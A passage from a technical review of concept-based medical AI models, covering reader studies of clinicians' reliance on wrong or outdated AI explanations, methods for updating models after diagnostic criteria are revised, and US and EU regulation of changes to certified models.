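| Agreement when the model was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

Seeing the model's diagnosis made clinicians more accurate, but adding concepts raised accuracy by less than one percentage point, which was not statistically significant. With concepts, 52 clinicians became more accurate, 34 became less accurate and 30 did not change. Overall agreement with the model rose significantly. Agreement with the model's mistakes also rose, but not significantly. The 95% interval for that change ran from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 10.9, so the study does not settle whether concepts make wrong advice more persuasive.

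Clinicians also rated their confidence in their own diagnosis and their trust in the model's, each on a scale from 1 to 10. Chanda and colleagues report that concepts raised confidence by 12% and trust by 18%, but these percentages make the change look larger than it was. The paper's average ratings for the model's high-certainty and low-certainty predictions imply that confidence and trust each rose by only about a quarter of a point, or 3% to 4%. The larger figures are probably averages of the percentage change for each image, a method that counts a rise from 2 to 4 as +100% but a fall from 4 to 2 as only −50%.

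The display used the words "strong evidence" for features where the model's confidence was high and weaker wording for the others. This made no difference to trust, which averaged 6.95 when the model's confidence was high and 6.96 when it was not.

### Trust and shared reasoning

The researchers tested whether clinicians trust a model more when its reasoning matches their own. For each image, they scored the overlap between the features the clinician had chosen in the first round and the model's features, from 0 (none in common) to 1 (identical). They then compared this overlap with trust, using only cases in which the clinician and the model gave the same diagnosis.

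When the clinician and the model had both diagnosed melanoma, trust rose with the overlap between their features, though the correlation was only 0.23. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.10) when both had diagnosed a naevus, and 0.087 across all these cases. As a check, the researchers repeated the calculation with trust ratings from the second round, before clinicians had seen the model's features, and found no significant correlation.

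The odd result for naevi may be due to one labeller, who had explained most naevi in the training data as a "melanoma simulator", a mole that resembles a melanoma. The model learned to give the same explanation, and many of the clinicians disagreed with it.

Clinicians who looked at the same image shared little of their reasoning. The average overlap between two clinicians was 0.28, about the same as the 0.27 between clinicians and the model. This is unsurprising, given the low kappas for dermoscopic features. A clinician who sees a concept-level explanation will often find that it differs from their own, even when the model is up to date.

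### A second study with eye tracking

A later experiment did find a gain in accuracy. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, asked 76 dermatologists to diagnose 16 images each, half of them melanomas. They first saw only the model's diagnosis. At least two weeks later, they diagnosed the same images again, this time seeing a named, outlined feature as well as the model's diagnosis. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, a statistically significant difference. It improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

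The increase of 2.8 percentage points amounts to less than half an image per person. It was statistically significant among the 51 dermatologists who took part by webcam (77.8% to 81.0%) but not among the 25 who wore a dedicated eye-tracking device (84.0% to 86.3%).

Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons why concepts helped more in 2025 than in 2024. The dermatologists had only one task, because they no longer had to rate confidence and trust. The model was more accurate, at 86.5% instead of 81%. The display also showed only the explanation the model was most confident about, which was easier to take in and more likely to be correct.

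The newer model also differs in that it predicts the diagnosis and the features through separate outputs, so that it can learn from images without feature labels. As with the commercial knee software, the displayed feature does not determine the diagnosis. The 2025 result is therefore evidence about showing concepts to clinicians, but not about a strict CBM.

The eye tracking recorded fixations, which are moments when the gaze rests on one point. With concepts on the screen, dermatologists made an average of 16.7 fixations when they agreed with the model and 22.7 when they disagreed. Without concepts, the averages were 14.2 and 19.6. Dermatologists therefore looked more closely when they disagreed with the model, whether or not concepts were shown. In cases where the model was wrong, the researchers found no significant difference between the displays.

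### The fixed order of the rounds

Both melanoma studies always showed the concepts last, on lesions the participants had already diagnosed, so any improvement from practice counts as an effect of the concepts. In the 2025 study, a practice effect of half an image per person would explain the whole gain. Repetition could also explain the small increases in confidence and trust in the 2024 study, since people may feel surer about a task they are repeating.

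The 2025 paper argues that the first round probably had little influence, citing research in which doctors were poor at recognising radiology images they had seen before. But people can get better at a task, or more used to a screen, without remembering particular images. The order could also have hidden a benefit if participants lost interest by the last round. Showing the concepts first to a random half of the participants would have separated these effects.

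### Text and heatmaps on chest X-rays

Other studies avoided this problem or tested wrong advice more directly, but they used different kinds of explanation. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant assessed 80 X-rays with an AI that suggested one finding per X-ray, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time.

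The participants saw 20 X-rays with no explanation, 20 with a heatmap, 20 with a sentence or two of text and 20 with both. The researchers randomised the order of the four blocks. The model had learned to write its explanations from real radiology reports, so the text, similar to a list of concepts, named the visible evidence for a finding, including its location and severity.

The type of explanation made no significant difference to participants' average accuracy across all the X-rays. But when the AI was wrong, people who saw only text were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those who saw a heatmap, and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both. Participants still liked text best. On average, they thought the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the two were equally accurate.

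Three radiologists also rated how much of each explanation was factually correct, separately from whether the AI's suggestion was right. When a wrong suggestion came with a largely accurate explanation, people who saw a text explanation were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI than people who saw no explanation. Inaccurate explanations helped people notice wrong suggestions, especially when the explanation included a heatmap.

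### Language-model explanations for the public and for doctors

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared people with different levels of expertise. In the first experiment, 623 members of the public each judged whether 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a naevus. The AI was right about ten of the 12. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see the AI's prediction alone or with one of three additions: a heatmap, similar images or an explanation written by a language model.

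| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Language-model explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The written explanations had the largest effect in both directions. They often cited the criteria that doctors use for melanoma. In one case, the AI mistook an atypical mole for a melanoma and gave the mole's mismatched halves as the reason. The mole did look irregular, so a lay person could see what the text described and had little reason to doubt the conclusion.

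In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians named up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of skin diseases. Wrong AI predictions barely changed their accuracy with any of the displays. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians resisted bad advice. However, the physicians' first choice was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so wrong advice could hardly lower their accuracy. A physician who replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would also have kept the same score.

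A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is better evidence that expertise helps. The researchers counted people as deferential if they were right only when the AI was right. A larger share of students than physicians were deferential, even after adjustment for other differences.

### False categories, tumour cells and autism criteria

A mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), which Sánchez summarises, found the largest effect of wrong advice. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested BI-RADS category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category.

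| Experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps reflect both the help from correct suggestions and the harm from wrong ones, so they overstate the harm. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the answers. Even so, when the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists gave wrong answers most of the time.

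Rosbach and colleagues found a smaller effect in pathology. They asked 28 specialists, most with more than 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the specialists repeated the task with an AI that displayed its estimate, the cells it had detected and example images to explain its reasoning. The AI reduced the average error, but in 38 of the 560 aided estimates (7%), a specialist whose first estimate was on the correct side of an important 25% threshold moved to the wrong side, matching a wrong prediction by the AI. In another 29 cases, correct advice fixed a mistake.

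The 7% is a share of all aided estimates, including those for which the AI was right, so the rate among wrong predictions must be higher. Some of the 38 specialists' changes might also have happened without the AI, because people vary when they repeat an estimate. No group made both estimates unaided, so we don't know how often that happened.

An autism study used a display much closer to that of a CBM, but its results are very uncertain. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 21 clinicians and trainees each reviewed the records of four children, two with software support and two without. The software underlines sentences that describe behaviour relevant to autism and labels each with one of seven DSM-5 criteria. It then applies the DSM-5 rule to the criteria it found and suggests a decision.

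Participants made the right decision in 57% of cases with the software and 67% without it, not a significant difference. When the software was wrong, trainees were right in none of 4 decisions and fully trained clinicians in 4 of 6. When it was right, trainees were right in 11 of 16 and trained clinicians in 9 of 16. The difference in pattern between the two groups was statistically significant, but the figures for wrong advice come from only ten decisions about two children. The researchers had also accidentally left a sentence in one of those children's records stating that the child had autism. The software suggested otherwise, and four of the six participants who used it for that child got the decision wrong.

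### Why the results differ

| Study | Participants | Display | Result when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chanda and colleagues, 2024 | 116 clinicians | Diagnosis, with or without named and outlined features | 67.9% agreed with features shown, 63.0% without (not significant) |
| Kayser and colleagues | 85 doctors and students | Finding, with text, heatmap, both or neither | Accuracy 6 to 7 points lower with text alone than with a heatmap or both |
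| Xu and colleagues, public | 623 lay people | Diagnosis, alone or with one of three explanations | Accuracy fell by 15 to 21 points, most with written explanations |
| Xu and colleagues, physicians | 153 primary care physicians | The same | Little change, from a very low starting point |
| Dratsch and colleagues, from Sánchez | 27 radiologists | BI-RADS category | 20% to 46% correct, depending on experience |
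| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 pathology specialists | Percentage, detected cells and examples | 7% of all aided estimates changed from right to wrong |
| Leroy and colleagues | 21 clinicians and trainees | Sentences labelled with DSM-5 criteria, and a decision | 4 of 10 decisions correct |

Expertise accounts for part of the variation. In the mammography study, more experienced people followed wrong advice less often, but they still sometimes followed it. In the pathology study, more experienced people relied less on advice in general. The comparison of physicians with students and the small autism study are consistent with these findings.

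It is less clear whether experience also helps clinicians benefit from concept-level explanations. In the 2024 melanoma study, clinicians who were more involved in dermoscopy gained slightly more from them, and the group that rarely used dermoscopy lost the most accuracy. The 2025 study found no such link, but it measured experience by years of practice rather than involvement in dermoscopy.

Text that names the evidence for a conclusion persuaded non-specialists more than a heatmap did, both on X-rays and on skin photographs. This may be because text gives users an argument they would otherwise have to work out from the highlighted area. The melanoma studies combined words with an outline on the image, much as the X-ray study did when it showed text and a heatmap together, which did not lead to the overreliance seen with text alone. That may be why concepts in the melanoma studies increased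 agreement with wrong diagnoses only slightly, if at all. Many CBMs list findings without locations, which is closer to text alone.

The timing of AI advice can also affect how much physicians defer to it. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned people to see the AI's suggestion before or after making their own first diagnosis. Among physicians who saw written explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI came first. The order did not change final accuracy overall, since deferring helps when the AI is right. In the 2025 melanoma study, the model's diagnosis appeared with the image, so the dermatologists could not commit to their own opinion first.

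### Why outdated explanations may be harder to spot

In all these studies, the advice was wrong by the standards of the time, so participants could in principle have recognised the mistake by applying the criteria they had learned. An outdated explanation might match those criteria, because the clinician and the model learned the same outdated definition. Clinicians could then accept outdated explanations more readily than ordinary mistakes, although this is an inference that none of the studies tested.

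A radiologist who trained with the 2013 edition of BI-RADS can check a model's explanation carefully and still miss that it uses an outdated definition, if the model was trained on labels from the same edition. For example, the model might describe a mass with two gentle undulations as "oval". The radiologist might notice the undulations, remember that an oval mass may have them, and agree. Under the current edition, the mass is "lobulated", which is slightly more suspicious.

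Two findings from the melanoma studies make this plausible, but neither is strong support. Clinicians trusted a melanoma diagnosis somewhat more when the model's features matched their own, although the link was weak and did not hold for naevi. Dermatologists also made fewer eye fixations on an image when they agreed with the model, but this does not prove that they would have overlooked an error.

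Some revisions change a rule but leave the finding alone. For example, a solitary dilated duct can now count as benign, but an outdated model would correctly report the duct and then wrongly call it suspicious. The X-ray study has a closer parallel for this kind of error. People in that study were more likely to agree with a wrong suggestion when it came with largely accurate text than when it came with no explanation.

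Experience might also protect clinicians less than usual. Experienced people presumably resist wrong advice by comparing it with what they know, but clinicians who learned an earlier edition of the definitions would find that an outdated explanation matches their knowledge. The most experienced clinicians who have not kept up with revisions could be the most likely to be misled, because they trained longest ago.

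Adding terms to a vocabulary could lead to errors of omission. A model trained before BI-RADS named the echogenic rind on ultrasound has no output for it. The British screening readers missed more cancers when the AI failed to mark them, and a radiologist might similarly overlook a finding the model cannot list.

### The case that clinicians would notice

Clinicians who know the new criteria may well spot an outdated explanation, and a named concept could make this easier. A radiologist who has learned that mammography reports no longer use "microlobulated" would see at once that a model using the word is out of date, but could not tell from a diagnosis of "suspicious" alone which edition of the criteria the model follows.

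Some evidence suggests that, for clinicians who are up to date, showing concepts might be safer than showing only the diagnosis. Clinicians in the 2024 melanoma study disagreed with the "melanoma simulator" explanation, so they did not accept every concept the model displayed. Dermatologists looked longer when they disagreed with a diagnosis, and inaccurate explanations helped the X-ray readers reject wrong suggestions.

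How far this protects patients depends on how many clinicians have adopted the new definition. Many pathology reports left out the name NIFTP after the renaming, which suggests that adoption can be slow. The argument is also weaker when a revision keeps the old name, as with "oval".

General training about AI may not be enough either. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received deliberately wrong suggestions from a language model still reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered ones. The trial did not test whether teaching clinicians the revised definitions would help.

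A clinician who spots an outdated concept may do better to disregard the model's diagnosis than to correct its input. As the earlier worked example showed, entering the concept's correct value under the new definition can make the prediction worse if the label head is still based on the old one.

### A reader study that would settle the question

A reader study could test both arguments by comparing outdated explanations with ordinary wrong ones. It would need cases whose correct classification changed in a revision and cases the revision did not affect. All cases should have biopsy or follow-up results, so that researchers could measure harm to diagnosis as well as disagreement about terms.

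The main difficulty is that researchers cannot randomly assign which edition an experienced clinician learned. They could instead recruit medical students who have not yet studied the subject and teach a random half the old definitions and the other half the new ones. To check whether the results hold for people with established habits, they could also give practising clinicians a short test of the new definitions, then train a random half in them.

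Each participant would go through the following steps:

1. They diagnose a case alone and record the findings they see.
2. They see the model's diagnosis, either by itself or with concepts. The concepts are current, outdated, or wrong under both editions.
3. They give a final diagnosis and say whether they accept each concept.

Outdated concepts and ordinary wrong concepts should lead to wrong diagnoses equally often and be shown with equal confidence. Otherwise, participants might accept one kind more often only because its errors were less obvious. Each participant should see a different set of cases under each display, in random order, to avoid the weakness of the melanoma studies.

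The main outcome would be how often clinicians switch from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one. If outdated explanations are harder to spot, clinicians who learned the old definitions should switch more often after seeing an outdated concept than after seeing an ordinary wrong one, and those who learned the new definitions should not. If clinicians with current knowledge notice outdated concepts, training in the new definitions should remove most of the difference. Similar results for trained and untrained clinicians would count against both hypotheses and suggest that clinicians follow the model without comparing its concepts with what they know.

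Such a study would need to be much larger than the autism study, which had ten decisions after wrong advice. If people switched in 25% of cases after an ordinary error and in 35% after an outdated concept, detecting that difference with 80% probability would take about 325 independent decisions of each kind. A real study would need more, because decisions by the same person tend to be similar and only cases that participants first diagnosed correctly would count.

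## Updating a model after its concepts change

Developers can update a concept model in several ways after a revision. The table lists them from the cheapest to the most expensive.

| Update | What it requires | Revisions it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Crosswalk | Stored labels and a conversion rule | Renamings and mergers |
| New label head | Concept values and current diagnoses for the training cases | Changed rules and removed concepts |
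| Edited concept labels | New expert readings of the affected cases | Moved thresholds |
| New concept predictor | Images labelled for each new or redefined concept | Splits and added concepts |
| Full retraining | All the images, with current concept labels and diagnoses | Any revision |

One update often makes another necessary. A developer who replaces a concept output, for example, usually has to refit the label head too.

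Expert time is likely to cost far more than computing time. In *Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) retrained a concept bottleneck model (CBM) on the knee X-ray data in about five hours on one graphics card. A radiologist would need about 600 hours to relabel the 36,369 observations at one minute each. Faster retraining therefore saves little if the revision also requires radiologists to read the X-rays again.

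### Approximating retraining

Lin and colleagues developed a shortcut based on influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would have differed if its training data had been different. Training adjusts a model's parameters until the total error on the training cases stops falling. At that point, the slopes of the individual cases' errors add up to zero. Correcting a label changes the slope for that case, so the total is no longer zero. The shortcut estimates the parameters that would bring it back to zero:

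new parameters ≈ old parameters − H⁻¹ × (slopes with corrected labels − slopes with old labels)

H is the Hessian, which measures how quickly the total slope changes as the parameters move. The calculation is one step of Newton's method, a standard way to find the lowest point of a curve. Lin and colleagues use that name only for adding new training cases, but their formula for corrected labels has the same form.

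For example, suppose a model has one parameter, the predicted share of patients with a finding, and training minimises half the squared error. If 300 of 1,000 patients have the label "present", the parameter settles at 0.3. A revision then moves 200 of them to "absent". Each correction changes the total slope by 1, and the curvature, H, is 1,000, so the parameter falls by 200/1,000 to 0.1. Retraining would give exactly the same answer because the curvature of squared error is constant. In a deep network, the curvature changes as the parameters move, so the estimate becomes less reliable as the correction gets larger.

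A CBM needs two such steps, one to update the concept predictor and one to update the label head, whose inputs have now changed. The label head step uses all the original training cases, so a hospital that has only the finished model cannot do it.

To remove a concept, the method fixes that concept's output at zero, adjusts both stages to that constraint and then deletes the output. The adjustment lets the label head adapt to having no information from the concept, which entering zero in an old model does not. Lin and colleagues note that the method also extends to adding concepts, but they tested only removal.

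The table shows results on the knee data. The F1 score combines sensitivity and predictive value, and 1 is perfect.

| Update | F1, retrained | F1, shortcut | Time, retrained | Time, shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One concept label changed in 3% of cases | 0.883 | 0.881 | 298 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| One concept removed | 0.845 | 0.841 | 259 minutes | 2.3 minutes |
| Training cases added (10% of the set) | 0.880 | 0.881 | 324 minutes | 2.5 minutes |

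The shortcut was more than 100 times as fast as retraining and almost as accurate. The accuracy gap was slightly larger when concepts were removed on Derm7pt, the dermoscopy dataset, with an F1 of 0.770 after retraining and 0.761 with the shortcut.

These were easy tests, however. Changing one of ten concept labels in 3% of the knee cases alters only 0.3% of all the labels, so a model without the update might have scored about the same. In a harder test, the researchers flipped 10% of the concept labels in the bird photographs, trained a model on them and then used the shortcut to correct it. The corrected model's F1 was within 0.003 of the retrained model's. When they made the corrections in ten rounds instead of one, the approximation errors did not build up.

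All of these changes were random. But a revision can change most of the positive labels for one concept, always in the same direction, and no published study tests the shortcut on that kind of change. The shortcut also needs the corrected labels as input, so experts still have to provide them.

### Adding outputs for new concepts

Other methods let a model take on new concepts without being retrained from scratch. In *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model*, Du, Dou and colleagues (2025) cite newly discovered biomarkers as a medical reason for doing this. In their design, a vision-language model produces the concept values by scoring how well an image matches the text for each concept. A second network converts each concept's text into that concept's weights in the label head. A developer can therefore replace the whole list of concepts and get a working label head after one more pass through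 the training data.

Du and colleagues tested the design on general images, such as birds and everyday scenes. In medicine, its success would depend on whether the vision-language model can recognise features such as an echogenic rind. The design would also miss a revision that changes a concept's definition but keeps its name, because the same text, such as "oval", would produce the same scores and weights as before.

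Old images may no longer be available when a new concept arrives. *CI-CBM* (2026) generates artificial stand-ins for the earlier images and uses them to learn how the new concept relates to the old categories. *Retroactive Concept Bottleneck Models for Exemplar-Free Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) stores statistical summaries of the earlier images instead. If the concept layer stays fixed, the summaries give the same training error for the label head as all the original images would.

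That could help a hospital that has to delete patients' images, but only with the label head. The detector for the new finding would still have to learn from newly labelled images. Both methods also assume that new categories are added while the old ones keep their meaning.

### Keeping the definitions fixed

Cho, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tree of Concepts*, deliberately keep the concepts fixed while the rest of the model adapts. Their concepts come from a decision tree instead of a panel of experts:

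1. A small decision tree learns from the first batch of patients. It sorts them into groups by rules on recorded data, for example "over 70 with a low platelet count".
2. The researchers freeze the tree and treat each group as a concept.
3. A neural network learns to predict each patient's group, and a label head learns to predict the outcome from the group probabilities.
4. When a new batch of patients arrives, the network and the label head train on a mixture of new cases and stored old ones. The tree labels the new patients automatically.

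The researchers tested how well the method predicted death in hospital among intensive care patients in MIMIC-III, using data from the first 24 hours. They divided the patients into batches by admission period in one test and by age group in another. After each batch, they measured the AUROC (0.5 is no better than guessing) on that batch and all earlier ones. Every model in the table could also train on stored old cases.

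| Model | Periods: earlier batches | Periods: current batch | Ages: earlier batches | Ages: current batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Neural network | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Boosted trees | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Tree of Concepts | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

Tree of Concepts came first in every column, but its lead over boosted trees was only 0.01 to 0.02. The standard errors were about 0.02 and each test had three runs, so the lead could be due to chance. The results for admission periods also need caution, because the public version of MIMIC-III shifts each patient's dates at random to hide the true year.

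Much of the method's stability came from the stored cases. Without them, its score on earlier admission periods fell from 0.78 to 0.57, even though the tree was still frozen. Two other datasets provide better evidence for freezing the tree. When Cho and colleagues built a new tree for every batch instead, the score on earlier batches fell from 0.80 to 0.73 for heart disease and from 0.59 to 0.49 (on a different measure) for diabetes.

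Freezing the rules makes sense when the patient population changes, because the rules still mean the same thing. If a hospital starts to admit more people over 70, "over 70 with a low platelet count" still describes the same kind of patient. That group's risk may change, but the label head can learn the new risk.

After a revision, the frozen rule may be out of date. SOFA-2, for example, raised the platelet cut-off for three points from 50 to 80. A frozen concept with a cut-off of 50 would still exclude a patient with a count of 70. Cho and colleagues' check on the explanations would not detect this, because it measures how often the network agrees with the frozen tree. They acknowledge that their setup assumes stable data definitions, and leave updates to the concepts for future work.

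One advantage of the design is that its concepts are rules on stored measurements, so after a revision a developer could write a new rule and have software relabel every patient. That would not work for a concept like an irregular margin, which someone has to judge from the image.

### Criteria stored as text

Some models keep the clinical criteria outside the neural network, where a developer could in principle replace them. *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning* describes MedCBR, which does this for breast images. A neural network estimates the probability of cancer and detects findings such as an angular margin. A language model then writes an explanation based on these results and a summary of the BI-RADS guideline.

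Replacing the summary might change the explanation, but it would not change the probability of cancer or the detected findings, because the network derives them from the image alone. The ultrasound version has outputs for 15 findings, which do not include a lobulated shape or an echogenic rind. A new guideline text could describe both, but the language model would have no way to detect either in an image.

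The guideline also shaped the network during training. Another model used it to write a report for each training image, and learning from these reports raised the network's AUROC from 0.936 to 0.942 on ultrasound and from 0.832 to 0.840 on mammograms. A complete update would therefore mean rewriting the reports and retraining the network.

Some evidence suggests that the guideline text affects the explanations. A radiologist scored how well systems assigned BI-RADS categories in a sample of 20 cases. MedCBR scored 86% on ultrasound and 80% on mammograms, compared with 73% and 65% for a similar system without the guideline. The two systems may also have differed in how well they detected the findings, so the text may not explain the whole gap.

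### Criteria stored as rules

The brain tumour model in *TRACE* stores its criteria as numbers. A network estimates a tumour's size on two scans, and fixed formulas calculate the change and compare it with thresholds. The thresholds come from RANO 2.0, the 2023 edition of the standard criteria for judging how brain tumours respond to treatment. For example, a volume increase of at least 40% counts as progression.

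A developer could change that threshold in one line of code, but a learned label head makes the final decision. The head receives the tumour measurements as well as the results of the threshold tests, and it would keep the weights it learned under the old criteria. Changing the threshold without retraining the head could therefore have little effect, or an unpredictable one.

The rules would be simple to replace if they were used without a learned head, but they performed poorly on their own. Even with the reference measurements instead of the network's estimates, they had an average F1 of 0.346 across the four response categories, compared with 0.477 for TRACE. They missed 41% of progression cases and all 26 complete responses. The paper suggests that the experts who labelled the scans also considered steroid treatment, patients' symptoms and disease that is hard to measure.

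A difference between editions may also have contributed. Suter, Knecht and colleagues released the labels in *The LUMIERE dataset* (2022), before RANO 2.0 appeared. *Automated RANO 2.0-Aligned Response Assessment for Glioblastoma Clinical Trials* cautions that these labels are not full RANO 2.0 assessments. TRACE therefore uses the newer thresholds to predict labels that experts assigned under earlier criteria, although nobody has measured how much this matters.

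### Whether anyone has tested a replacement

Neither the MedCBR paper nor the TRACE paper reports replacing one edition of the criteria with another. No published study appears to have done so with any concept-based medical model.

The nearest test involves language models. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 1,709 changes to clinical guideline recommendations for *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*. They gave 14 models the old recommendation with evidence from the updated guideline and asked for a current recommendation. Another language model then judged whether each answer recognised the change and whether it applied the change in full.

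| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Applied the change in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (the best) | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 91.3% | 82.4% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |

The version of MedCBR that the radiologist scored used a language model with 8 billion parameters, between the two Qwen models in size. If that model handled a new BI-RADS summary the way the Qwen models handled new guidelines, it would often apply the changes incompletely. Two clinicians reviewed 300 of Qwen3-4B's answers, and of the 144 that applied a change incompletely, they judged 61 clinically wrong.

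Performance also varied with the kind of change. When one recommendation replaced another, Qwen3-4B recognised 94.5% of the changes but fully applied only 41.1%. It kept outdated content in about 11% of answers when a revision extended eligibility to more patients, compared with 3% when one added a new recommendation. Telling the model to prioritise the new evidence reduced outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3% of answers overall, but did not significantly increase the share that fully applied the change.

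The models' input in this test included both the old recommendation and the new evidence. Replacing MedCBR's guideline text would remove the old version from the prompt, which might help, but the language model could still retain that version from training.

Updating a model can also change answers that should stay the same. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* describes a liver cancer guideline that redefined who is at high risk but kept the same next step for patients with normal test results. Models trained on the new version can wrongly change their answer for those patients. Tests of replacement criteria should therefore include cases that the revision does not affect.

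### A shared vocabulary for skin images

A developer with several datasets has to update all of them, which is easier if the datasets use the same concepts. *Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology* (Wermelinger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2026) combined four skin datasets under the 48 concepts of SkinCon to create SkinLex, which has 20,411 records.

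| Source | Records | How the researchers obtained the concepts |
|---|---|---|
| SkinCon | 3,642 | Existing labels |
| DermaCon-IN | 5,405 | Existing labels |
| MM-Skin | 7,500 | A language model extracted them from captions and dialogues |
| PASSION | 3,864 | A language model extracted them from expert captions |

More than half of the records therefore depend on text. Captions usually mention what is present, so a finding the writer left out may count as absent. The language model also reduced more than 6,000 diagnosis names to nine broad categories. Wermelinger and colleagues say its output needs further checks by people and other models.

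Labels with the same name can have different meanings. MM-Skin supplies 96.7% of the "blue" labels in SkinLex, and it contains photographs, dermoscopic images and microscope slides, where blue can be the colour of a stain.

If a revision removed one concept, the others might make up for it. The researchers used the combined dataset to train models that predicted the nine categories from the concept labels alone. Removing any one concept made little difference, and they could drop up to 18 of the 48 without a statistically significant fall in AUROC, or eight on a stricter measure for rare categories. The remaining concepts may not be enough for finer distinctions, since 74% of the records belonged to a single category, inflammatory disease.

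If a concept were only renamed, one crosswalk from old names to new ones could update all four sources. Splitting a concept would be much harder. PASSION supplies 92.4% of the labels for excoriation (scratch marks), and these labels came from captions. If dermatologists divided excoriation into two types, someone would have to look at the images again unless the captions mentioned the difference.

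TRACE did not add two other collections of brain scans to its dataset, to avoid mixing different definitions under the same names. Attempts to reconstruct response labels for those collections from changes in tumour volume had given ambiguous results near the boundaries between categories.

### US rules on changes to a cleared model

Before releasing an updated model in the United States, the manufacturer of a cleared device normally needs to make a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if the update could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or if it makes a major change to the device's intended use.

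Congress created an alternative in December 2022. A manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes it describes without another submission. The FDA's guidance for AI devices, which the agency finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, asks for three documents:

- a description of the planned changes
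- a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it and releasing the update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes

The changes must keep the device within its intended use, and the guidance recommends that they be specific enough for the manufacturer to test. If an update departs from the plan, the ordinary rules apply again.

### EU rules on changes to a certified model

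Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, most diagnostic software needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that governments authorise to assess devices. For the highest-risk devices, the notified body must approve any change that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use. For other certified devices, the manufacturer must tell the notified body if it plans substantial changes to its quality management system or to the range of devices the certificate covers.

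The regulation also requires manufacturers to keep their clinical evidence up to date and take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, so a manufacturer would find it hard to justify ignoring a new official definition, even if its software had not changed.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. Changes that the provider specified in advance and documented for the original assessment do not count, which makes this rule similar to the FDA's plans.

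Under the Act, a hospital that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system takes on the legal duties of the provider. Replacing the guideline text in a system like MedCBR could count as such a modification if the manufacturer had not planned for it.

As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. The Act originally set them to start in August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as August 2028.

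### Whether a revised definition is a planned change

None of these laws mentions revised disease definitions, so the answer depends on how regulators interpret the general rules. The kind of revision probably matters most.

Renaming a concept is the simplest case. If the screen shows "layering" instead of "milk of calcium" but every prediction stays the same, the manufacturer could probably document the change without a new submission.

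Change control plans are well suited to redefined findings. A manufacturer could state in advance that after each new edition of BI-RADS it will relabel the affected images, retrain the relevant outputs and release the update only if accuracy stays above a set level. But the manufacturer cannot know what the next edition will contain, and the FDA wants plans to describe specific changes. A plan to update existing margin terms would therefore be easier to defend than a plan to adopt whatever the next edition contains.

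A model update is more likely to need a new submission when the disease itself has been redefined. Suppose the FDA had cleared a model to detect thyroid cancer before pathologists reclassified NIFTP. The manufacturer could argue that the intended use was still "detecting thyroid cancer", so the update only kept the model accurate. A regulator could reply that "thyroid cancer" now covered different patients and that the original accuracy figures included tumours that no longer counted as cancer. The change would also affect treatment, since patients no longer diagnosed with cancer may need less surgery. The regulator's argument seems stronger unless the plan had specifically covered such a reclassification.

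### Who has to relabel the reference data

In both the US and the EU, the manufacturer is responsible for the evidence behind an update. Under the FDA's guidance, the protocol in a change control plan should explain how the manufacturer will establish the correct answers for its training and test data. Under the AI Act, the provider is responsible for labelling, and the data should be as free of errors as possible. These rules do not require medical committees to relabel existing datasets or publish a crosswalk when they revise a definition. The manufacturer may pay outside experts to do this work and may need hospitals to give it access to the original images.

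The test data need to be relabelled along with the training data. In the earlier example of a narrowed definition, a model that applied the new definition perfectly would be 80% correct on the old labels, while the outdated model would be 100% correct. A manufacturer that relabelled only its training data could therefore reject a good update because the update failed the test in the manufacturer's plan.
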